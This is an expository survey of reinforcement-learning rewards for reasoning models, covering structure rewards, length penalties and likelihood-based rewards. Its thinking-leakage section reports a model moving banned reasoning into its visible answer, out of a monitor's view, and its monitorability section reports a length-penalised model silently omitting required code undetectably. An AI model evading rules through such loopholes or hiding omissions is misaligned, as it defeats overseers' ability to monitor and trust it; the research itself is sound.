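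The paper's headline results come from a combined reward for format and moderate length, and they differ between versions. The preprint's abstract gives a score of 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 33.3% on AIME and 57.6% on a test of predicting a program's output. Both AIME scores appear in the preprint's results, each from training on a different set of problems. The test has only 30 problems and the model had one attempt at each, so the scores differ by two problems. Training on right answers gave a score of 26.7% with either set, two problems fewer than the lower score.

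### Choosing among named moves

Rules about structure deal with the reasoning more directly. In *MetaAct-RL* (Xi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a chain of thought is a sequence of moves, and at each step the model chooses one of three:

- **Forward reasoning** takes the solution a step further.
- **Critique** comments on a step the model has already written.
- **Refinement** rewrites an earlier step, with or without a critique to go on.

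The model learns the moves by imitating examples. To produce each example, one model wrote a solution, then a second criticised it and the first revised it over several rounds. The researchers kept only the exchanges that ended in a right answer and rewrote them as continuous thoughts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this variety. After fine-tuning, 65.4% of the model's steps were forward reasoning and 34.6% were critique or refinement. After further training on outcome reward with a KL penalty, the shares were 73.4% and 26.6%, and the responses were shorter.

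Xi and colleagues could have paid the model for each critique, but that would invite empty ones. Their main remedy instead changes where the model starts. In half of the training attempts, it begins from a partial solution that has just gone wrong. In the multiplication example, it might have to continue from "17 × 20 = 350". If it carries on with 17 × 4 = 68, it gets 418 and no reward. If it goes back and corrects the product, it gets 408. Critique and refinement now lead to right answers more often than forward reasoning does, so ordinary outcome reward favours them. (A second slip that cancelled the first would also earn the reward, as before.)

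With these restarts and a reward for length, critique and refinement made up 46.0% of steps. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, average performance over six tests was 7.99 points higher for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.17 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains come from the special fine-tuning data, the restarts and the length reward together. The experiments show that a model trained with outcome reward stops using a fixed set of moves unless the moves help it produce right answers.

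### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Some methods reward structure directly, with no menu of moves and no check on the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, turn each response into a map and reward the map's shape. The name stands for Structure Aware Reinforcement Learning. The software builds a map in four stages:

1. It splits the thoughts into steps, using the breaks that the model puts between them.
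2. A separate small model converts each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A clustering algorithm groups steps with similar vectors. For mathematics, the number of groups is roughly the square root of the number of steps. The groups are supposed to correspond to functions such as planning, calculating and checking, though nobody labels them.
4. Each group becomes a point on the map. Two points are linked if a step from one group comes directly before or after a step from the other.

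The idea for the reward comes from small-world networks, such as social networks, in which neighbours tend to be linked to each other and any two points are only a few links apart. Earlier studies had found that answers are more often right when a map of the reasoning has these properties.

The reward uses two quantities. The clustering coefficient $C$ looks at each point with at least two neighbours, takes the share of pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked, and averages over the points. The path length $L$ is the average number of links between two connected points. The reward lies between 0 and 1:

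$$\mathrm{SR}=\tfrac{1}{2}C+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

Suppose a model plans, calculates, checks and then stops. The map of its reasoning is a chain of three points. The two neighbours of "calculate" are not linked, so the clustering coefficient is $C=0$. The distances between points are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is $L=4/3$ and the reward is 0.43. If the model returns to planning after the check, the chain becomes a triangle with $C=1$ and $L=1$, and the reward rises to 1 even if there was nothing left to plan. Changing a number in the reasoning from 340 to 350 would hardly affect the map.

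The highest reward goes to a map in which every point is linked to every other, which is denser than a small-world network. A model could approach this by repeatedly switching between kinds of step. A response with 100 steps has about ten groups and 99 transitions, more than enough to link all 45 pairs. This did not happen in the team's checks. On the 2025 AIME problems, the share of possible links present rose from 12.9% to 27.8%, and only 0.143% of the trained model's responses had every link. But training lasted only about 50 updates, and longer training gives a model more opportunity to learn this behavior.

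The abstract reports average gains of 9.1% with PPO and 11.6% with GRPO on four sets of mathematics problems. These are relative gains over Qwen3-4B before any of this training, which averaged 64.51%. (The paper's results put the GRPO gain at 11.9%. The 11.6% belongs to a variant that rewards only clustering.) The comparison with other rewards is more informative:

| Reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
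| Right answers | 70.18% | 71.66% |
| Structure (SARL) | 70.38% | 72.16% |
| Both, equally weighted | 71.06% | 71.58% |
| Agreement with the majority answer | – | 71.12% |
| Low uncertainty about the answer | – | 71.45% |

With GRPO, four very different rewards, three of which use no answer labels, produced final scores within about a point of one another. Each result comes from a single training run, so their order means little. The close agreement suggests that much of the gain has a common cause. One possible cause is that fewer responses were cut off by the token limit after training. On the 2025 AIME problems, the untrained model's responses averaged 7,728 tokens, and the limit during training was 8,192. If the tests used the same limit, many responses must have been cut off before reaching an answer. Every reward in the table made responses shorter, so each would have helped the model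 to finish.

Like format reward, SARL improved a Llama model much less than checking answers did. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.70% to 20.65% with SARL, compared with 23.34% when it was rewarded for correct answers.

The evidence that structure goes with accuracy is better when the samples all come from one model. Wang and colleagues took 256 responses from the untrained model to each of 30 problems and picked the response with the highest structure reward. This choice was right on 50% of the problems, compared with 23% for a random choice. No method of choosing could have done better, since the other half of the problems had no right response among the 256. After the model was trained on the structure reward, its accuracy was higher, but choosing by that reward no longer matched a perfect choice. It was right on 60% of the problems, while a perfect choice would have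 been right on 80%.

SARL may be most useful for tasks with no right answers to check. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, SARL with PPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.91 to 40.26 when GPT-4o was the judge. The gain was only 4.36 points when a Claude model was the judge, though the two judges' scales are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is only a proxy for good reasoning and that their tests do not establish whether the thoughts are faithful.

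### Thinking after the thinking block is closed

The strictest rule about tags is to leave nothing between them. Qwen3 models have a no-thinking mode that does this for quick replies. In thinking mode, the model opens a thinking block, reasons, closes the block and answers. In no-thinking mode, the software puts an empty, closed block into the prompt, so the model goes straight to the answer. The model cannot break the rule because the software writes the tags.

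*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B in no-thinking mode with GRPO and outcome reward. On 90 AIME problems, the model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from an average of 1.3 to 13.0 per answer. The thinking block was still empty, but the reasoning had moved into the answer, which the paper calls thinking leakage.

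Longer answers could also mean that the model had learned something new, so the team measured how closely they resembled the original model's thinking. For each token $y_t$ of an answer $y$, they compared two probabilities from the original model: $P_{\mathrm{think}}$, after a thinking prompt, and $P_{\mathrm{quick}}$, after a no-thinking prompt. The answer's score is the average log-ratio over its tokens:

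$$\mathrm{score}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{think}}(y_t)}{P_{\mathrm{quick}}(y_t)}$$

A higher score means that the text looks more like thinking. After training, an answer outscored one of the original model's no-thinking answers 94% of the time. Before training, this rate is 50% by definition. The rate after training was 86% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 84% for one with 1.7 billion.

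Next, the team tested whether this resemblance was responsible for the gain in accuracy. A model represents each token internally as a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates. For each layer, the researchers found eight directions along which the original model's activations differed most between its two modes. Then they let the trained model answer the problems while a copy of the original model read the same text. At every token, they replaced the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original's:

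$$h_{\mathrm{trained}}\leftarrow h_{\mathrm{trained}}+QQ^{\top}(h_{\mathrm{original}}-h_{\mathrm{trained}})$$

The columns of $Q$ are the eight directions, and the replacement leaves everything outside them unchanged. In a fresh sample of answers for this test, the original model scored 0.189 and the trained model scored 0.411. The replacement lowered the trained model's score to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain. Replacing eight random directions removed none of the gain, and replacing the eight directions in which activations varied most removed 22%. The opposite swap, which gave the original model the trained model's values, carried over half of the gain.

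The replacement also cut the answers from 7,000 tokens to 4,200, so the eight directions might control how long and how carefully a model works. In that case, replacing them would also disable any new skill that needs long working. A further experiment makes this less likely. The team exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change in the model's parameters by up to five. Accuracy peaked at 0.72, below the 0.74 that the original model achieved in thinking mode. At three times the trained change, 51% of the answers contained a tag closing a thinking block that the model had never opened. The tag usually came about nine-tenths of the way through, where the original model closes its block in thinking mode. The original model never wrote this tag in 1,260 no-thinking answers.

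The outcome reward seems to have caused the leak, because thinking made right answers more likely and the rule against it covered only the text between the tags. When Zhu and colleagues compared the original model's answers to the same question, the right ones looked more like thinking than the wrong ones, by only about 3 percentile points on average. But one GRPO update on these answers shifted the model's activations towards thinking mode, and the shift disappeared when the team shuffled the advantages among the answers.

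### Where form rules hold

How well a form rule works depends on how much following it lowers the outcome reward. Putting thoughts between tags barely affects performance, so the outcome reward does not push the model to break the rule. Keeping to one language slightly lowers coding performance, and models do it less consistently without a language reward. A ban on thinking lowers performance much more (accuracy drops from 0.74 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B), which creates so much pressure to think that even a small loophole is enough for the model to get around the ban.

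A developer could also check the answer for reasoning, but a list of forbidden words such as "wait" would leave the model free to reason in other words. A strict enough limit on the answer would keep reasoning out of it, but would probably also remove most of the gain in accuracy.

Rules on form are still useful because thoughts are easier for people and judge models to read when they are in one language, in a known place and in short steps. But software that reads only the thinking block would have found nothing in the trained Qwen3-8B, even though the model reasoned at length in its visible output a few tokens after that block.

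## Limits on the length of the thoughts

Length is the easiest property of the thoughts to measure, since software only has to count tokens. It also most directly affects how long users wait and how much a response costs. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote more than a page before answering "How much is 1+1?" Researchers call this overthinking. The usual remedy is a length penalty, a term in the reward that scores a longer response lower than a shorter one with the same answer.

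### Why thoughts grow longer than they need to be

Suppose a model calculates that 17 × 24 = 408, confirms the result by a second method and then answers. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so the update reinforces the check as strongly as the calculation that found the answer. This would hardly matter if right and wrong responses contained equal amounts of extra checking, because the updates for and against checking would roughly cancel.

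In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and located the sentence in each chain of thought where a correct answer first appeared. As training went on, checking words became more common both before and after that sentence. Among responses to the same prompt, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. The difference was slight at first, but GRPO can amplify it. Some of the checking after the correct answer appears may still be worthwhile, because the model, unlike the researchers, had no answer key.

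The remedy is to edit responses during training. Software cuts off a successful chain of thought soon after the answer appears, has the model write its answer from there, and gives the edited response a higher score than the original. The original's update leaves out the part both versions share, so training doesn't discourage the reasoning that led to the answer.

Another cause is how GRPO computes its updates. The usual version averages each response's update over its tokens, so it penalises each token less in a long wrong response than in a short one. With an advantage of −1, the update pushes down each token of a 400-token response by 1/400, but each token of a 1,200-token response by only 1/1,200. Among right answers, the same averaging favours short responses, so the net effect depends on how often the model fails. Dr. GRPO avoids this bias by dividing by a fixed constant instead of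 the response's length.

The choice of training problems also affects the length of the thoughts. Developers often remove easy problems because GRPO gets no training signal when every answer in a group is right. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that the model then trains mostly on problems that need long solutions and learns to associate length with reward. They also argue from information theory that, on average, extra text never increases uncertainty about the final answer. That is true, but a token that carries no information leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the argument does not show that padding helps.

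Outcome reward can also shorten thoughts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's thoughts grew longer during training, but *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) started from models that already reasoned at length. Ordinary GRPO cut Qwen3-4B's average response from 8,809 tokens to 5,689 and raised its accuracy by a point. Any study of a length penalty therefore needs to compare its results with the same training without the penalty.

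Wang and colleagues propose a test of whether a model's responses are longer than they need to be. They compute the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same prompt. They call it overthinking if the correlation is negative on average, meaning that right answers tend to be shorter, and underthinking if it is positive. The test is only a rough guide, since a wrong attempt may run long because the model is stuck, in which case shortening it would not make it right. On hard competition problems, the team also found that accuracy kept rising as they allowed longer responses.

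### A penalty on right answers only

Arora and Zanette's reward is zero for a wrong answer. For a right answer $y$ with $L(y)$ tokens, it is

$$R(y)=1-\alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{L(y)-\mathrm{mean}(L)}{\mathrm{std}(L)}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the right answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=0.2$, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90. The reward is 0.95 for a right answer one standard deviation shorter and 0.85 for one that is a standard deviation longer.

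A right answer always earns more than $1-\alpha$, so even a very long one earns more than a wrong one. Lengths are compared only between responses to the same prompt, so an answer to a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens isn't penalised for being longer than an answer to an easy one.

Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not lower the accuracy of an ideal model. The proof assumes that the model can give any probability to any response and that it can produce a right answer to every prompt. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one then always raises the reward. Real models are less flexible, since the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt. A model that learns to stop early on easy problems, where this is harmless, may also stop early on hard ones.

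Moderate values of $\alpha$ shortened responses substantially with little loss of accuracy. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With $\alpha=0.1$, its responses to MATH500 problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With $\alpha=0.2$, its responses to the 2024 AIME problems shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. With $\alpha=0.4$, responses shortened quickly, but accuracy fell more.

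Training with no penalty also shortened the responses to both sets of problems. Compared with that run, training with $\alpha=0.2$ used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, so the larger percentage saving came where long thoughts were least useful. Imitating the shortest right answers worked less well, and gave a worse trade-off between tokens and accuracy than cutting the original model off at a token limit.

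### When length pushes as hard as correctness

A simpler penalty makes the main danger easier to see. Suppose right answers lose 0.2 for every 1,000 tokens, and a group of four contains two right answers and two wrong ones:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | 0.92 | +1.18 |
| Right, 1,200 tokens | 0.76 | +0.80 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.99 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.99 |

Correctness still dominates here. GRPO reinforces both right answers, the shorter one somewhat more.

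Now suppose that all four answers are right, two at each length. The rewards are 0.92, 0.92, 0.76 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.08. After GRPO divides by it, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two right and two wrong answers would get the same advantages with no length penalty, so length now affects the update as strongly as correctness did. Reducing the penalty to 0.02 per 1,000 tokens would leave these advantages unchanged. For the same reason, a small weight on a judge's score doesn't limit its influence when every answer earns the same outcome reward.

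Arora and Zanette note that $\alpha$ can cancel out of their own formula in the same way. When they tried dividing by the standard deviation, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and does not scale the result. In the example, the advantages would then be about ±0.11 for the four right answers and +0.67, +0.45 and −0.56 for the mixed group.

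Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, show how the scaled version can go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and the same sigmoid penalty, at $\alpha=0.2$. Accuracy held for about 40 steps and then collapsed. The table gives average accuracy over five tests, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, and response length as a share of the original model's:

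| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 74.1% | 100% |
| GRPO | 82.3% | 72.7% | 98% |
| GRPO with penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 71.9% | 55% |
| GRPO with penalty, after the collapse | 68.5% | 32.1% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 74.4% | 53% |

Part of the problem is that a penalty relative to the group's average has no natural stopping point. However short the responses become, some are still longer than average, and if the spread shrinks in proportion, the sigmoid treats lengths of 400 and 450 tokens the same way as 4,000 and 4,500. Correctness should regain its influence once the model starts to fail, but by then the model may write long enough solutions so rarely that GRPO has none to reinforce.

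### Keeping the pressure in check

GRPO-λ, the last row of the table, is Dai and colleagues' remedy. At each step, it ranks the prompts in the batch by their share of correct answers and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. The rest get the ordinary outcome reward. Accuracy stayed stable for the full 100 steps and ended 1.5 points above the best that the plain penalty achieved, with responses 47% shorter than the original model's.

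The penalised groups are those in which nearly every answer is right, so the pressure on length within them is not reduced. GRPO-λ seems to work because answers in the other 80% of groups are rewarded for correctness alone. The team reports that accuracy was hard to maintain when the penalty covered too large a share of the batch.

LEASH uses a target length instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, give a right answer a score $r$ of +1 and a wrong one −1, and subtract a penalty only from responses that exceed the target $L_t$:

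$$R=\mathrm{clip}\Big(r-\lambda\max\big(0,\tfrac{L}{L_t}-1\big),\,-1,\,1\Big)$$

After each step, the strength $\lambda$ rises in proportion to how far the average response exceeds the target length, and it falls if the average is below the target. With a target of 4,000 tokens and $\lambda=0.1$, a right answer of 6,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.95 and one of 3,000 tokens gets 1. A wrong answer gets −1 at any length, because that is the minimum reward.

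The target probably contributes as much to stability as the adjustment does. LEASH also divides by the standard deviation, so the size of $\lambda$ largely cancels out in a group of correct answers that all exceed the target. But once every response in the group is within the target, there is no penalty for the division to magnify.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, LEASH's adaptive length penalty cut the average response from 15,727 tokens to 5,873 and raised accuracy from 33.1% to 33.9%. A fixed penalty reached 31.5% accuracy with 6,635 tokens. The stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking model lost accuracy as its responses got shorter. With a target of 12,000 tokens, its responses shrank by 26% and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.6%. With a target of 8,000, they shrank by 38% and accuracy fell to 70.1%, barely above the 69.9% of a fixed penalty at the same length. A tight limit evidently still reduces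 accuracy even when the penalty is adaptive. The 60% reduction reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the smaller model.

Another approach is to count reasoning steps instead of tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) noticed that token penalties could lead models to split their reasoning into fragments. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a penalty wrote about 27 segments per response. Under two existing token penalties, it wrote 52 and 142, most of them very short.

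Their method, Group Relative Segment Penalization (GRSP), splits the thoughts at words that typically open a new step and sorts the segments into classes by length. With $n_k$ for the number of segments in class $k$, the reward is

$$R'=R-\alpha\sum_k w_k\,\frac{n_k-\mathrm{mean}(n_k)}{\mathrm{std}(n_k)}$$

The weights $w_k$ are largest for the shortest segments, which were more typical of failed solutions. This weighting encourages fewer, fuller steps. The trained model averaged 21 segments. With the weights reversed, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed.

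GRSP shortens responses only slightly. Adding it to GRPO reduced the average response from 3,643 tokens to 3,427, about 6%, while accuracy went from 64.9% to 64.6%. With a simpler algorithm, the reduction was 1%. The two token penalties lowered GRPO's accuracy to 63.8% and 62.7%, so the main benefit of counting segments instead of tokens was a smaller loss of accuracy.

All these penalties can still discourage right answers. Suppose a group of sixteen has eight right answers of 400 tokens, seven right answers of 1,200 tokens and one wrong answer. Under the penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, the average reward is 0.79. The longer right answers earn 0.76 and get an advantage of −0.15, so the update makes them less likely. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that when nearly the whole group is right, some long right answers will inevitably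 earn less than the average reward.

They also object to penalties that apply to wrong answers. In a group where every answer is wrong, such a penalty trains the model only to fail more briefly. Their own method, GR³, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length, which leaves a reward of zero at zero:

$$\hat R=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ the group's average. They chose the largest $\alpha$ at which a right answer of average length would almost never have a negative advantage, and they discarded groups in which every answer was right. On the 2024 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 57.1% with 11,079.

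The same team tested Arora and Zanette's penalty over 800 steps, eight times as long as the original training. Accuracy on AIME held up, but on the easier MATH500 it fell to 60.5% at $\alpha=0.2$ and 76.0% at $\alpha=0.01$, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. Even a very small $\alpha$ did not prevent the drop on MATH500, so the good trade-off after 100 steps may depend on stopping early.

### Shorter thoughts without a penalty

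A developer can also favour short thoughts without taking reward away from long ones. Wang and colleagues give an extra push to the shortest right answer in each group and leave the rest of GRPO alone. They call this Implicit Compression Regularization (ICR). Its results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems, compare well with those of two penalties:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
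|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 8,809 |
| GRPO | 69.5% | 5,689 |
| ICR | 71.3% | 4,716 |
| Penalty near a fixed limit | 66.3% | 4,712 |
| Penalty relative to the group | 60.3% | 2,993 |

ICR and the fixed-limit penalty produced responses of almost exactly the same length, but their accuracy differed by five points, so how a method shortens the thoughts matters as well as how much. One likely reason for the difference is that ICR never directly suppresses long correct answers. In the team's other runs, stronger penalties also gave worse accuracy at a given length.

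Bounhar and colleagues shortened solutions without changing the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking first on a mix with a large share of moderately easy problems, removing only those the model always solved, and then on a smaller set of harder ones. The easy problems supplied frequent rewards for short solutions. Average length over six tests fell from 11,491 tokens to 5,712, and average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.6%.

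All of that gain in accuracy came from one test, a set of Olympiad problems, where the score rose from 4.6% to 47.4%. This was probably in large part because the original model often ran into the limit of 42,000 tokens; its responses averaged nearly 30,000. Average accuracy on the other five tests barely changed (73.1% before and 72.8% after), which is still a good result given that the responses became half as long.

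It is less clear how much of the shortening came from the easy problems. Training stopped every response at 16,000 tokens, and a response without an answer received no reward, so the limit acted as a penalty on very long thoughts. More than 15% of responses reached the limit at the start of training. Bounhar and colleagues compare their model with its starting point and with other published models, but not with one trained under the same limit on harder problems. Dai and colleagues provide some independent evidence that easy problems shorten thoughts. They found that overly easy training data made thoughts shrink rapidly, although their runs included a length penalty and the shrinking was a problem there.

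### What shorter thoughts leave out

Besides affecting accuracy, a length penalty can discourage a model from thinking at all, because it penalizes necessary steps as well as redundant checks. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the advantages that different rewards gave to several kinds of response to 200 mathematics problems. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty, a right answer with no working had an advantage of 1.25, while one with concise working had 0.81. Another penalty gave both 1.04. When a model can answer correctly without thinking, such penalties don't reward it for keeping its thoughts, and sometimes reward it more for omitting them.

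Han and colleagues propose a reward that depends on content. It measures how much easier the response $a$ is for the model to predict when the question $q$ is present:

$$R_{\mathrm{SA}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{ppl}(a\mid q)}{\mathrm{ppl}(a)}$$

Perplexity (ppl) measures how unlikely each token is under the model, on average. Text that draws new information from the question scores well, while repetition adds little because the model can predict it from what it has already written. With this term added to outcome reward, the answer with no working had an advantage of −0.04 and the concise solution had 1.15. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.4% accuracy with 894 tokens, compared with 69.1% and 1,031 tokens for outcome reward alone.

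Missing thoughts also make it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists length penalties among the reasons that monitorability may decline. The paper measures monitorability by multiplying two rates. The first is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating on a test, that a monitor flags, and the second is the share of cases without that property that it passes. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, and random guessing scores 0.25.

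Scores generally rose with the length of the thoughts. A smaller model that thought for longer could be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that thought briefly, though it needed more computation. However, the researchers varied length by changing how much reasoning they asked for, not by training with a length penalty. A model asked to write less may leave out different things from one trained to be brief.

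In a more direct test, experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty, then gave it about 5,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. The model answered each question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When it switched to the hinted answer, the experimenters counted its thoughts as faithful only if they used the hint as a reason for the choice. Surprisingly, the faithful share rose as the penalty shortened the model's responses, and the same happened with two other models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The shift towards shorter thoughts alone could explain at most half of the increase, and the experimenters found no convincing explanation for the rest.

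Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, that the penalty made thoughts less faithful. The results differ mainly because Arora and Zanette used a looser test, which searched the thoughts for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Suppose a model writes that the professor favours A but that it should work the problem out for itself, and then answers A. The word search counts those thoughts as faithful, but the stricter test does not. When the experimenters applied a similar test for mere mentions to Arora and Zanette's models, they largely reproduced the original result. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

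The two findings are therefore compatible, because a length penalty can remove passing mentions of a hint while making open reliance on it more common among the remaining cases. Which change matters more depends on the monitor. A monitor that looks for admissions would do better with the shortened thoughts, but one that looks for any clue to what influenced the model would lose some evidence.

The same experiments showed several changes in behaviour, none of which the experimenters considered critical. On requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models refused curtly more often and explained their refusals less often. In 100 ordinary conversations, a judge model detected no clear change in invented facts, confusion or tone. But the model did take more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, it was right 84% of the time, compared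 with 94% before training. In half of its failures, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word. It returned to the slower method when prompted to go step by step.

Another task was to move one function out of a block of computer code and return the whole block. The model whose thoughts had been shortened the most made the change, copied the code up to the place where the function had been, and often stopped there. It omitted only code that needed no editing. When the experimenters rearranged the block so that later parts did need editing, it completed the task. The omission still broke the instruction to return the whole block, and a judge model that read the thoughts could not detect the decision to leave code out.

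## Rewarding thoughts that make a known answer more likely

Rules on form and length apply regardless of what the thoughts say. With a known answer, trainers can also score the content without a judge model. After the model writes its thoughts, software appends the known answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Thoughts that raise this probability earn a higher reward. Because the model doesn't have to generate a new answer for someone to check, the method can also be applied to long answers such as proofs, which a simple program can't verify.

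### Thoughts as a hidden step

In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that influences the data but doesn't appear in them. A set of questions and answers records each question $q$ and its known answer $a^*$, but the thoughts $z$ that lead from one to the other are missing. The probability of the answer is therefore an average over all the thoughts the model might write:

$$p_\theta(a^*\mid q)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid q)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)\big]$$

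Language models normally learn by maximising the logarithm of the data's probability. Here the average sits inside the logarithm, and a few samples give a biased estimate of it. The usual way round this is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs:

$$\log p_\theta(a^*\mid q)=\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)\big]$$

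Samples do give an unbiased estimate of the right side, so trainers can maximise that lower bound instead.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 with no thought, 0.4 after thought A and 0.05 after thought B. Relative to no thought, the reward is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ for A and $\ln 0.5\approx -0.69$ for B. If the model writes A and B equally often, the average probability is 0.225, so the left side of the inequality is $\ln 0.225\approx -1.49$. The right side is the average of $\ln 0.4$ and $\ln 0.05$, about −1.96. The two sides would be equal if the answer had the same probability after every thought.

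The gradient of the lower bound has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid q)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)\big]$$

The first is ordinary reinforcement learning on the thoughts, with the answer's log-probability as the reward. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the known answer, with the thoughts as part of the input. The exact gradient of the left side has the same two parts but weights both by the probability itself:

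$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)}{p_\theta(a^*\mid q)}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid q)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)\Big)\right]$$

In the example, the weights are 1.78 for A and 0.22 for B. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward in the first term. If the baseline doesn't depend on the thought, subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

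### Using ordinary text as the answer key

Any text can supply known answers, since the words so far act as the question and the next words as the answer. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, had a model write a short thought after every token of a web page and then predict the next few tokens. Unfamiliar thoughts made its predictions worse at first, so a small extra network decided how much weight to give the predictions made with the thought. The reward for a thought was

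$$r(z)=\log p(\text{next tokens}\mid z)-\log\bar p(\text{next tokens})$$

The baseline $\bar p$ is the average probability over the thoughts sampled at the same place. Without the extra network, A would earn $\ln(0.4/0.225)\approx 0.58$ and B would earn −1.50. The team discarded negative rewards like B's because this made training more stable, though they acknowledge it may bias the updates.

They trained Mistral 7B on technical web pages and then tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Thinking barely improved the prediction of most tokens and helped mainly with hard ones, such as the name of a theorem. Some of the most useful thoughts nearly stated the text that followed. For instance,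 before the words "trickiest for students", the model generated "in some sense - to be the more difficult".

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a similar reward during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. The model writes a thought of up to 2,048 tokens before a single token $x_t$, and the reward is

$$r(z)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)-\log \bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

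The baseline here is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes without a thought. After each step, each parameter in the copy is set to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. Training applies the gradient only to the thought tokens, so the gradient's second term is absent.

With this baseline, a positive reward means that the thought helped. But the baseline has no effect on the updates in the published algorithm, which samples a group of thoughts at each position and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. All the thoughts in a group have the same baseline, so it cancels. With A and B as the group, the advantages are +2.08 and −2.08 whatever the baseline is. If every thought in a group makes the prediction worse, training still reinforces the least harmful one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose a slow-moving baseline partly to prevent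 reward hacking, but it can't do that through these advantages.

The method nonetheless beat ordinary pretraining. On a set of mathematics and science tests, it improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 30.3% to 36.0% (the abstract's 19% is the relative gain), while ordinary pretraining on the same billion tokens raised the score to 30.9%. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checked answers, the scores were 42.5% with RLP and 39.9% with ordinary pretraining. Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so another comparison used equal compute for both methods, which gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% against 38.0%.

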